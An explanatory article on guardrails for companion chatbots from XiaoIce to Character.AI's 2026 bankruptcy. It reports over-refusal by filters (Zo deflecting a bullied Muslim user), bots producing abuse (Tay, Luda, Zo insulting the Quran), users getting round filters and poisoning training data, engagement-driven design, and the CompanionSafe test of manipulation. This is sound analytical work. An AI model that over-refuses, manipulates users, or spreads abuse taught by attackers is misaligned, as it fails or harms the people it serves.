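# Guardrails on consumer companion chatbots and their side effects, 2014 to 2026

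## Companion chatbots and the kinds of guardrail

A companion chatbot is a conversational program offered mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The best known are XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014; Replika, a customisable friend or partner from the US company Luka; and Character.AI, a site where people chat with characters that other users have written. Their makers have spent more than a decade trying to stop them from abusing or manipulating people, or becoming a habit that users cannot break. A guardrail is any measure, such as a word filter or an age limit, meant to prevent harm from a chatbot or its use. A side effect is a harm or drawback that a guardrail itself causes, sometimes to the people it is meant to protect.

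An assistant is a general-purpose conversational model offered mainly for tasks and information. ChatGPT and Claude are assistants, whatever people use them for.

### Where the line blurs

The difference between companion chatbots and assistants began as an engineering distinction. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) sorted conversational systems by the number of turns a session ought to last: one for a web search, one to three for a personal assistant such as Siri, three to seven for a booking system, and ten or more for a "social chatbot", Microsoft's name for a companion. A long session for a simple request is a sign of failure in an assistant, but session length was the measure of success for XiaoIce, whose average in China reached 23 turns. In one of their examples, a user asks XiaoIce the time. The program has the answer but first replies with something else, gives the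 time only at the end, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion by its persistent character and continuing relationship, whereas an assistant answers a question and the session ends. This description of an assistant fit ChatGPT when it came out in 2022 but fits it poorly now. In *All too human?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin did not count ChatGPT as a companion because OpenAI had neither built nor marketed it as one, and because it could retain too little of a long conversation to sustain a relationship. The memory limit no longer applies, since assistants now store facts about their users and carry them from one chat to the next. When Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) searched Reddit for people who described a romance with an AI for *Technically Love*, their search terms included ChatGPT as well as Replika and Character.AI.

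Companion chatbots have also taken on practical tasks. By 2018, XiaoIce had more than 180 "skills", including weather reports and help with shopping. The most workable way to distinguish companions from other chatbots is still by the purpose for which a company offers its product, though that is a weak guide to what any particular user does with it.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Between 2014 and 2019, companion chatbots mostly looked up their replies. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-documented case. XiaoIce first rewrote the user's message so that it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. Classifiers then labelled the topic, the intent and the user's mood, and added details from the user's profile, such as age, gender, interests and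 occupation. The program used all this to search a vast store of message-and-reply pairs and retrieve up to 400 candidate replies. A neural network composed up to 20 more to cover subjects missing from the store. A ranking program then scored the candidates for their fit with the conversation, the user and XiaoIce's persona. A persona is the stable character a chatbot presents (its name, manner, stated role and way of relating to the user). XiaoIce sent the top candidate, or a stock line if none was usable.

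The pairs first came from social networks, forums and news comments. Once XiaoIce had users, pairs from its own conversations were added to the store. These numbered more than 30 billion by May 2018 and came to supply 70% of its replies. Filters removed personal information, inappropriate content and anything out of character before a pair was stored. This helped with safety because most of what the bot could send had already been checked. But nobody could read 30 billion pairs, so the bot could repeat anything the filters had missed, including material from its own past conversations.

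Today's companions compose each reply afresh. At the centre is a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). A typical system works like this:

1. An input filter, often a smaller model, checks the user's message and may block it or trigger a fixed response.
2. The company's software assembles one long text out of the persona instructions, stored memories of the user, the recent conversation and the new message.
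3. The language model continues that text, word by word, until the reply is complete.
4. An output filter checks the draft, then releases it, replaces it or calls for another.
5. The software may save new facts about the user for next time.

On Character.AI much of the persona text comes from the public: whoever creates a character writes its description, its greeting and some sample dialogue.

If C stands for the assembled text and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the words of a reply R, the model assigns that reply the probability

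p(R | C) = p(r₁ | C) × p(r₂ | C, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, r₁, r₂) × …

XiaoIce's neural network used the same formula on a far smaller scale. The persona instructions and the memories are part of C, so they change the probability of every word but don't rule any word out. An instruction never to encourage self-harm makes such a reply improbable, but a long, dark role-play is also part of C and can make it probable again. A filter, by contrast, either allows or blocks the text it checks.

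The language model normally retains nothing between messages. A companion "remembers" a birthday because the software has added it to the text the model reads before replying. A company can therefore replace the model and keep the memories, and the user may then find that the companion still recalls the old facts but talks in an unfamiliar way.

### Where guardrails act

The company can intervene at each stage of this process, and also outside it, through the rules about who gets access and what it tells people.

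| Where the guardrail acts | Example |
|---|---|
| What the system may learn | XiaoIce's engineers removed inappropriate content from its store of replies |
| What input it accepts | Zo, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016, deflected messages about politics or religion |
| What output it releases | Character.AI added a filter in 2024 to block harmful replies to teenagers |
| What character it plays | XiaoIce's designers made its persona reliable, sympathetic and modest |
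| Who may use it, and for how long | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 |
| What the company tells users | Character.AI displays a notice that its characters are not real people |

Topic blocking, the method used on Zo, means refusing or deflecting whenever a listed subject or word appears. Some guardrails span several rows. A crisis protocol is the set procedure a chatbot follows when a user shows signs of suicide risk or self-harm. It begins with a check on the input and usually ends in a fixed output. An age limit depends on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age.

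Removing harmful replies from a retrieval bot's stored set prevented most of its bad output. A language model can produce a vicious sentence even when its training text is harmless, so companies that switched to language models rely more on further training, in which people or other models grade the model's replies, and on persona instructions and output filters.

Filters, however, generally judge one message or a short stretch of conversation, so they tend to miss dependence, meaning use that a person finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other sources of support or harms daily life. A slur, which is one form of toxicity (abusive, hateful or sexually harassing output), is visible in a single line, but dependence can develop over thousands of messages that are each pleasant. Measures that change the persona, limit hours of use or restrict access to the product are more likely to address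 dependence, but they are also less targeted. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes Character.AI calling its steps on under-18s "more conservative than our peers".

### What guardrails cost

Every filter can miss harms, by letting through a harmful message or reply, and over-refuse, by declining or deflecting a harmless or legitimate message. For a given filter, a stricter setting reduces missed harms but increases over-refusals. A crude block can fail in both directions at once. For example, a companion that changes the subject whenever the word "suicide" comes up will deflect both a widow who wants to talk about how her husband died and a teenager in danger. After Character.AI tightened its protections for teenagers in December 2024, some users complained that the characters had become too restricted and had lost their personality.

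Disruption is a change by the company that alters or ends an existing relationship with a chatbot. It may affect people who did nothing the guardrail was meant to prevent. When Replika lost its erotic role-play in early 2023, one user quoted by Shevlin felt that the company had "lobotomized my Replika". How much a change hurts depends on attachment, an emotional bond in which the user values the chatbot as a particular partner or friend. An update that a newcomer never notices may feel like a bereavement to someone else. Chang and colleagues analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 whose writers described their own romantic involvement with an AI. Over time, discussion shifted from intimacy towards platform rules, technical faults and real-world consequences. People tend to post when something breaks, so the trend probably exaggerates how much the rules concern ordinary users, but it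 suggests that company policy has become part of these relationships.

Guardrails can also push users towards products that have fewer of them. Shevlin describes companions that hobbyists build on openly available language models. They rarely have many users, they get less scrutiny and have fewer safeguards, and some involve illegal content. It is hard to establish how many people switch to them because of a particular restriction, since a company can tell from its logs only that a user has left. That departure can look like a success in the company's own safety statistics.

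### Timeline

- May 2014: Microsoft launches XiaoIce in China.
- March 2016: Microsoft releases Tay on Twitter and withdraws it within a day, after users get it to post abuse.
- December 2016: Microsoft launches Zo, Tay's more heavily restricted successor.
- November 2017: Luka opens Replika to the public.
- September 2022: Character.AI opens its public test version.
- Early 2023: Luka removes erotic role-play from Replika.
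- November 2025: Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chat.
- January 2026: California's law on companion chatbots takes effect, and more state laws follow during the year.
- February 2026: OpenAI retires GPT-4o, a model to which many ChatGPT users had become attached.
- October 2026: Character.AI files for bankruptcy.

### Users and money

The published user numbers are large, but most are counts of accounts. Zhou and colleagues reported 660 million "active users" for XiaoIce and explained in parentheses that they meant subscribed users. Shum and colleagues, also at Microsoft, reported more than 100 million unique users. Fewer people were active in any one period; during a test on the Chinese social network Weibo, XiaoIce's active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Shevlin reports more than 10 million registered users for Replika, but this figure is some years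 old and doesn't show how many people still talk to it.

The most recent count is for Character.AI, which has more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). In January 2024, the site drew about 3.5 million visitors a day worldwide. Surveys count people rather than accounts. Chang and colleagues cite a finding that as many as 19% of US adults have used AI for romantic or sexual purposes, a figure that covers AI systems of any kind and includes people who tried it once.

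Companion chatbots usually make money from subscriptions. Character.AI is free to use, but in 2023 it began selling a plan, initially priced at $9.99 a month, that offered faster replies and no waiting room. Replika also has free and paid versions. A firm that depends on renewals has an interest in users who keep coming back, and the engineers' measures of success fit that interest. Shum and colleagues cited XiaoIce's longest single session, 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, as evidence of its value to users. Zhou and colleagues averaged engagement over one to six months, because a trick that lengthens one chat can bore people into leaving, while a useful skill that shortens a chat may strengthen the bond. They were still measuring engagement, so a user who benefited from talking less would have counted as a loss.

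Engagement has not guaranteed a profit. Investors valued Character.AI at about $1 billion in 2023, but by the time of its bankruptcy it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company's own filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told paying users that their subscriptions remained active and their billing was unchanged.

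A little-known firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the platform at auction with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. A court hearing on both sales is set for December 7 and 8, 2026. The platform sale includes users' chat histories and, according to the Illinois Attorney General, the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Those scores probably came from safety monitoring, in which case a guardrail produced some of the most sensitive data in the auction. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the buyer would be free to ignore requests to delete the data. Character.AI replied, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the buyer intends to keep the service running and that no accounts or data of under-18s will be transferred.

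## Users who teach a chatbot to be abusive

Users corrupt a chatbot when they feed it abusive material and it later repeats that material, or something modelled on it, to others. This can happen only if the bot carries something over from one conversation to the next. Someone who coaxes a vile reply out of a bot in a private chat has not corrupted it if the bot is unchanged for the next user.

A chatbot can also be toxic from the start because its developers trained it on toxic text. Meta ran large-scale studies and built safeguards for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it released in August 2022, but warned that the bot might still make rude or offensive comments. Fortune (2022) reported that it did so within days of its release. Cleaning the training data before launch doesn't prevent users from teaching a bot abuse later, and stopping it from learning from users doesn't remove toxic text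 already in that data. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which source caused an offensive reply, since it looks the same in a screenshot either way.

### Tay

Microsoft built Tay to find out whether a chatbot like XiaoIce would appeal to Americans aged 18 to 24. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had prepared Tay with "a lot of filtering", user studies with varied groups of people, and stress tests. Once the team was comfortable with the results, it chose Twitter to reach a larger group of users, because it expected Tay to improve through use.

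Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on March 23, 2016, and told the public that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. WGBH's *Microsoft chatbot snafu shows our robot overlords aren't ready yet* (2016) described Tay as designed to watch what others posted and repeat it back.

The simplest way to make Tay abusive required no learning. A user wrote "repeat after me" and then a slur or a slogan, and Tay posted the words under its own name. A screenshot of the reply could circulate without the request. PhillyVoice reported that the culprits were believed to come from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, while Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, also mentioned users of a similar site, 8chan. Users could also provoke offensive comments without the repeat function. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’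 AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016) that some users found this easy, apparently by repeating questions or statements that contained offensive words. Soon Tay was posting sympathetic references to Hitler. It is still unclear how many of the worst tweets were echoes and how many were learned.

Microsoft took Tay down after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is around 100 tweets a minute, too many for staff to read before they were posted.

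WGBH concluded that Tay apparently had no block on words such as "genocide", which is hard to reconcile with Lee's account of the filtering. But Tay did have some defences. When asked about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014, it gave a stock reply about a serious subject. According to Wikipedia, it also posted nearly identical tweets condemning GamerGate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world, which suggests that someone at Microsoft had scripted a line, either beforehand or during that day. Microsoft had probably prepared for the subjects it expected to cause trouble, and the attackers either picked other subjects or used an echo function that the preparations didn't cover.

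Microsoft's first statement blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Two days after the launch, Lee still called it a coordinated attack but took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian noted that Lee didn't explain the oversight. On March 30 Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs before the company withdrew it again. Zo, which followed in December, had much tighter limits on what it would discuss.

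### Bots that users taught on purpose

SimSimi, a chatbot app launched in 2002, made teaching the bot one of its main attractions. A user types a message and the reply SimSimi should give, and the bot may start using that reply immediately. One child could therefore teach it to answer a classmate's name with an insult, and the next child to type that name might see it. Complaints about obscene and abusive replies led to SimSimi's suspension in Thailand and Brazil.

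A chatbot that learns from its users can become abusive without a coordinated campaign. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (2025) examined about 8.8 million English messages that people sent to SimSimi between 2019 and 2022. The researchers scored each message with Perspective, a Google tool that rates how abusive text is likely to seem from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.7 or higher as toxic. By that measure, 4.02% of the SimSimi messages were toxic, compared with 0.83% of about 610,000 messages to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users had agreed to let researchers log their chats and may have been more careful about what they wrote, so the true gap could be smaller.

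Users sent these as ordinary messages, not as taught replies, but they suggest what a bot would pick up if it learned from everything its users typed. Four percent of 8.8 million is about 350,000 toxic messages. A filter that caught nine out of ten would still let through about 35,000, and a bot that looks up its replies can send any of them to any number of people.

Mitsuku's British developer, Steve Worswick, wrote most of the chatbot's replies by hand. It won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, five times. Mitsuku could learn facts from a user, but it repeated them only to that user unless Worswick approved them for everyone, so a troll who taught it a slur would be the only person to hear it back.

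*Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) describes a platform where users taught a shared chatbot its responses in everyday language. The system relied on its users collectively to detect malicious teachers, then used what those people had taught to identify later malicious lessons and limit their damage. Groups that arrive together, as Tay's attackers did, are harder to handle in a system that depends on many users, because their members can support one another.

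### Lee Luda

The Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The bot drew more than 750,000 users in three weeks. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) describes what followed. A week after the launch, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men, and guides circulated on how to turn the bot into a "sex slave". Other users found that Luda expressed hatred when asked about lesbians or pregnant women. Scatter Lab defended the bot on January 8 and suspended it a few days later, after allegations that the company had misused private messages.

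Many people saw Luda as a second Tay. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, rejected the comparison in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), saying that conversations with users did not go straight into Luda's learning system. But The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) reported that users could train the bot through personalisation. Oh agrees with Kim and adds that the hate speech began too soon for users to have taught it to Luda.

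The findings of South Korea's privacy regulator also support Kim. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 people. Luda then chose its replies from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. So its hateful lines were most likely messages that real people had once sent to a partner or friend.

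Those people may not have been bigots. Kim later pointed out that "I don't like that person" is harmless by itself but can be discriminatory in the wrong context. Similarly, a message calling something disgusting and creepy may have been about cockroaches, and become hate speech only when the program retrieves it to answer a question about lesbians. A reviewer who checks stored messages one at a time will miss this problem.

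Scatter Lab also had a keyword filter. Kim explained its weakness to Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*: the company had banned the biased and violent words that came up in a six-month pilot with some 2,000 people, and then 820,000 people talked to the bot. Some got round the filter without using a banned word. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes users who drew sexual replies from Luda with wording that was not explicit. This abuse took place within a single chat, and there is little sign that it changed what Luda said to anyone else.

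In April 2021, the regulator penalized Scatter Lab for its handling of personal data. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) put the total at 103.3 million won, or about $92,900. Users had uploaded their KakaoTalk chats to two of the company's apps, one of which, Science of Love, estimated how much a partner liked them. The terms of use mentioned "new service development", but the regulator did not accept this as consent to train a chatbot. Scatter Lab had not asked the other people in those chats for consent. The regulator also found that the company had made no effort to remove names, phone numbers and addresses from the training messages, and that it had collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

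Kim said that the company had stripped all letters and numbers from its database and that nearly all of the controversial screenshots were altered. But Cho and colleagues found chats in which a user raised an everyday matter, such as an address for a chicken delivery, and received what looked like someone's private information. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded users in a group lawsuit between 100,000 and 400,000 won each. Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

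For the second version, Scatter Lab said it had erased the old databases and was asking its app's users for consent again. It planned to have three people check each piece of data for discrimination, and to train the bot on the hostile messages users had sent it, much as Chkroun and Azaria had made use of bad lessons. By August 2022 Luda 2.0 was in a public test, as The Asia Business Daily's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* reported, and Scatter Lab had drawn up an ethics checklist with a government research institute. The full release followed late that year.

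The biggest change was that Luda would now compose new sentences instead of sending stored ones. This protected the people who wrote the old messages, but Scatter Lab could no longer check a fixed set of replies in advance.

### Control over what is learned

The most dependable defence in these cases was to control what entered the material that all users shared. XiaoIce's engineers filtered its conversations before adding them to the shared store, and Worswick read what Mitsuku's users had taught it. Neither method was tested against Tay's attackers, so it is unknown how well they would have worked. But an abusive lesson that never enters the shared store cannot reach a second user, whereas a word filter on the output has to catch the same abuse in every form it might take. Controlling users' lessons does not help when the problem is the developer's own data, as it was with Luda.

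The drawback is that the bot adapts less. Under Mitsuku's rule, a new slang word or a good joke from one user reached other users only after Worswick had read it, and one person could not have kept up with Tay's 100 tweets a minute. Using three reviewers for each item, as at Scatter Lab, is even slower and more expensive. SimSimi's open teaching caused trouble, but it also appears to have helped the app spread and kept its users involved. In the apology for Tay, Lee argued that developers can't foresee every misuse and have to learn from many people, often in public.

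Most companions now separate the two kinds of learning much as Mitsuku did. Saved memories affect only one user's chats, and the shared model changes only when the company retrains it. If the company retrains it on users' chats, abusive users can again influence the replies that everyone gets. In 2023 Weeks and colleagues showed that attackers could make a chatbot's later replies more toxic by planting toxic conversations in its training data.

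### Whether the users were to blame

Tay's behaviour resulted from Microsoft's design as well as from users' malice. The attackers chose the slurs, but Microsoft let strangers teach the bot what to say in public, with nobody checking. The campaign against Tay was real, and so were the guides to abusing Luda, but companies could have predicted such attacks and designed for them. Kim said that he had expected such behaviour from the company's experience with earlier services, and by 2016 strangers had been teaching SimSimi for years.

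Lee compared Tay with XiaoIce, which some 40 million people were using without a similar disaster. But XiaoIce had its filtered store, and the Chinese internet was already heavily policed, so the comparison can't show whether better users or better engineering prevented one.

Luda's users provide more direct evidence. Cho and colleagues collected 639 conversations that people had posted to a Luda forum in the first eight days of January 2021, before many trolls arrived there. About 42% were friendly or romantic, and 23% involved hate speech, contentious social issues or sexual harassment. In roughly half, the researchers saw no attempt to test the bot. These shares are weak evidence about Luda's users as a whole, because the conversations came from one forum and people tend to post striking ones. But in some conversations, Luda brought up offensive material first with users who had not been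 trying to provoke it, and those users said on the forum that they were astonished.

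## Topic blocking and over-refusal

Microsoft tried to keep Zo, Tay's successor, away from the subjects that had caused trouble. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that Zo would not discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter when it came out on the messaging app Kik. After Zo had declined to discuss politics four times, the reporter asked what it wanted to talk about, and it suggested who invented the first pickle.

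Changing the subject does little damage when someone is baiting the bot. It does more when the same words come up in ordinary conversation.

### How a trigger list works

The simplest way to block a topic is with a trigger list, also known as a blacklist or word filter. Engineers write down words and fragments of words. The software compares each message with the list, and if any entry appears anywhere in the message, it drops the reply the bot would have given and sends a stock line instead. If L is the list and m is the message, the rule is

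block(m) = 1 if m contains at least one entry in L, and 0 otherwise.

A keyword filter blocks any message that contains a listed term, regardless of the rest of the message. Adding a listed term to a harmless message gets it blocked, and users cannot get a blocked message through by adding an explanation of what they meant.

Many lists match fragments of words to catch variants of a slur. *Let’s Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O’Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes wordfilter, a public list for Twitter bots that rejects a draft tweet if any part of it matches an entry. The first four letters of "Pakistan" are a common slur for people of Pakistani descent. The list's creator, Darius Kazemi, said he was willing to lose a few words such as "Pakistan" and "homogenous" if that meant missing fewer slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues objected that a bot with this filter can't mention an entire country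 or its people.

### Zo's two kinds of error

In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a writer who had chatted with Zo for over a year described how it reacted to particular words. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion, or complained about all the talk of politics. It responded naturally to a remark about going to church on Sunday, but brushed the writer off when told that a song had played at a bar mitzvah. If the writer persisted with a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation, once with the message "like im better than u bye."

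Quartz noticed that nearly all the blocked subjects were ones that Tay's attackers had used. This would explain why Zo accepted mentions of church but rejected mentions of bar mitzvahs, because the trolls had targeted Jews and Muslims more than churchgoers. A blocklist compiled from past abuse will be filled with the names of the most abused groups, which members of those groups also use to talk about themselves.

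Microsoft would not explain why Zo blocked "bar mitzvah". It said that Zo combined machine learning with rules, so the system may have been more than a list of banned words. But Zo responded to flagged words the same way regardless of context, as a list would.

Zo still made offensive remarks despite this blocking. In 2017, in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter who had asked about healthcare, it called the Quran "very violent". When the reporter typed only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo gave an opinion on his capture. Microsoft said such answers were rare and that it had taken action to stop them. It had seen no organised attempt by trolls to corrupt Zo.

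A filter on what users type can't stop a bot from raising a blocked subject itself. When Zo insulted the Quran in reply to a question about healthcare, the question contained nothing for such a filter to block, and any check that Microsoft ran on Zo's replies also failed to stop the insult. A Muslim teenager could therefore have had Zo refuse to discuss a complaint about bullying, then seen it insult the Quran unprovoked in another chat.

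### Why bots handled race badly

Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, traced the problem to three features of the chatbots of the time.

The first was the text a bot learned from. Unless developers choose it carefully, this text over-represents some people's culture. In the researchers' own chats, Zo recognised many electronica bands made up of white men but had trouble with the names of Black hip-hop artists. A word filter can't fix this because it only removes material.

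The second was that language software had concentrated on how words fit together in a sentence and paid much less attention to who was speaking and why. In September 2017 the researchers told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they then asked, with a typo, what it thought, Zo replied "Choctaw", a Native people from the southeastern United States. The researchers suggested that Zo had linked the band's name with Indigenous peoples in general and produced the name of one. The reply contained no word that belongs on a blacklist, but the researchers considered it disrespectful because it treated thousands of distinct nations as interchangeable.

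The third was that engineers could not easily see or correct what a neural network had learned. Schlesinger and colleagues illustrated this with programs that learned to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler, rule-based program showed that the data led to a dangerous rule, that patients with asthma were at low risk. Those patients had survived because hospitals always gave them extra care. Researchers could find and remove that rule in the simpler program, but couldn't be sure of doing so in the network.

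The paper recommended that developers collect many kinds of conversation about race, build groups of specialised bots that can hand subjects to one another, and find ways to tune neural networks after training. Its evidence about Zo comes from a few conversations, so it gives little indication of how often such replies occurred. The second cause it identified matters much less now, because current language models can usually tell a victim of bullying from a bigot. Companies can now change a network's behaviour through further training, although they still find it hard to see exactly what it has learned.

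### When the purpose is censorship

XiaoIce avoided a different set of subjects. In November 2016, CNNMoney asked it about President Xi Jinping and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and concluded that it refused to acknowledge such topics (GantNews, 2016). *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reports that XiaoIce answered one message about toppling the Communist Party by asking whether the user thought it was stupid, since they would only take a screenshot. Microsoft confirmed that it filtered "a range of topics" but did not say whether it had chosen them for political reasons.

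The same software can serve safety or censorship, so the two must differ in purpose. A safety block should prevent harm to someone, such as the target of a slur, and its designers should count every harmless message it stops as a mistake. Political censorship exists to prevent discussion. When XiaoIce deflected a student who sincerely wanted to know what happened in 1989, the filter worked as intended, and better detection of context would only have made it more effective.

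Zo's refusal to talk about Brexit mostly protected Microsoft from embarrassment. The company told BuzzFeed News that Zo's controversial answers were a problem because they wouldn't encourage people to keep chatting.

Political blocking also missed some statements. In August 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent removed XiaoIce (XiaoBing in Chinese) and Turing Robot's BabyQ from its messaging app QQ. Darrow (2017) reported in *Uh Oh* that XiaoBing had said its "China dream is to go to America", and that BabyQ had answered no when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. XiaoBing's joke mocked one of Xi Jinping's slogans in words that would be innocent in almost any other context, so a list of forbidden names and dates would not have blocked it.

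Tencent confirmed the removal but didn't mention the remarks, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database, so it isn't clear whether officials ordered it. When Reuters tried BabyQ on its developer's website that week and asked whether it liked the party, the bot suggested changing the subject.

### Character.AI's filter on sexual content

Character.AI bans pornography, nudity and all other sexually explicit content, along with grooming and sexual extortion, according to ConductAtlas's May 2026 record of the company's rules. In 2024 a spokesperson said the company would never support pornography, as 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* reported. Several competitors allow and even encourage pornography.

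When someone creates a character, Character.AI's keyword filter checks the description for slurs and profanity. During a chat, another filter checks what the character writes and may cut off a reply halfway through. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) notes that filtering is difficult because the models are designed to create fictional worlds. Villains in these stories routinely make threats that would be alarming from a real person.

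For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.8 million characters on the site and analysed 1,468 of the most popular. About 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, from a marriage to a secret crush. Some 22% involved violence or abuse, and 8% featured the mafia or other organised crime. These themes are common in romance novels. The study covered what creators wrote rather than what happened in the chats, but its figures suggest that a filter that reacted to every sign of sex or menace would interfere with much of what people came for.

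The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts. Some users complained that the filter had started blocking kissing and cuddling, while bots could still insult people for their gender or a disability. Others shared ways to get around the filter. A smaller group reported that characters turned romantic or sexual unprompted, even in stories about parents and children. One user posted a warning about a bot that had described sexual coercion. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common, but Reddit users are not a representative sample, and someone who has had an upsetting experience may leave without posting about it.

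The site had good reason to be cautious. Until November 2025 it let teenagers use open-ended chat, and about a fifth of the popular characters with a stated age included someone aged 13 to 17. The keyword filter also missed obvious cases. Kieserman and colleagues found a character whose description called him a pedophile and reported it to the company, which still had not removed it several months later.

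Many of the objections were unrelated to pornography. One Reddit user said that a character from the fighting game *Street Fighter* would no longer fight. A 28-year-old user told 404 Media that she was not particularly looking for racy content but appreciated darker themes. Character.AI denied making major changes at the time and said that some users might have been part of a test, so the filter may not have caused every change users noticed.

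A year later the company accepted part of the criticism. Its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, wrote that the app too often filtered "things that are perfectly harmless". He told CNN (2025) that it might censor a mention of blood in a vampire story, and he wanted a filter that took better account of context. TechIssuesToday reported that the company changed the filter that August, but 404 Media later reported another user revolt, this time over guardrails, advertising and limits on use.

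### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong most of the times it blocks a message. Suppose users send a companion chatbot 100,000 messages, of which 0.5% are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would block 475 harmful messages and 1,990 harmless ones.

| Hypothetical messages | Blocked | Let through | Total |
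|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 blocks are correct, or about 19%. In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it blocks, then

share of blocks that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

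The result is so low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. The filter would have to wrongly block less than 0.5% of harmless messages, rather than 2%, for at least half its blocks to be correct. If 5% of messages were harmful, 71% of the original filter's blocks would be correct. A filter that works well on a site where abuse is common may therefore block mostly harmless messages on a site where abuse is rare.

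A 2% error rate also affects a companion's users more often than people who only occasionally ask an assistant a question. Someone who sends a companion 100 harmless messages a day would have about two blocked every day.

Those errors may affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 5% of the harmless messages in the example, or 4,975, come from Muslim users who often mention their religion, and that the filter wrongly blocks 20% of them, or 995. The other 995 wrongful blocks are spread over the remaining 94,525 messages, a rate of about 1%. The overall error rate is still 2%, but these users' harmless messages are blocked 19 times as often as everyone else's. Zo could have had a low overall error rate and still treated Muslim and Jewish teenagers as it did. A company can detect this only by measuring errors separately for the groups whose names and customs are likely to set off the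 filter.

### Filters built for companion talk

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 of these, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 200 similar-looking requests that a model should refuse. Testing both kinds matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. But tests like this mostly use single questions of the sort people ask an assistant, whereas harm from a companion chatbot may develop over a long conversation and depend on the user's relationship with it.

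Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that kind of harm in *CompanionSafe*. They wrote 1,300 settings, each with a user, a matching companion and a situation. One language model played the user and pushed the companion towards one kind of bad behaviour, such as manipulation, control or encouragement of self-harm. Another model, which wasn't told about the test, played the companion. Across ten models, the share of conversations in which the companion misbehaved rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven.

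The researchers then used the failures to train a filter, CompanionGuard, that reads the conversation and judges the companion's latest reply. They cut each failed conversation at the first bad reply and used the part before it as a safe example. A version trained on whole conversations wrongly flagged 45.9% of safe examples. Training on the shortened conversations reduced this to 27.1%.

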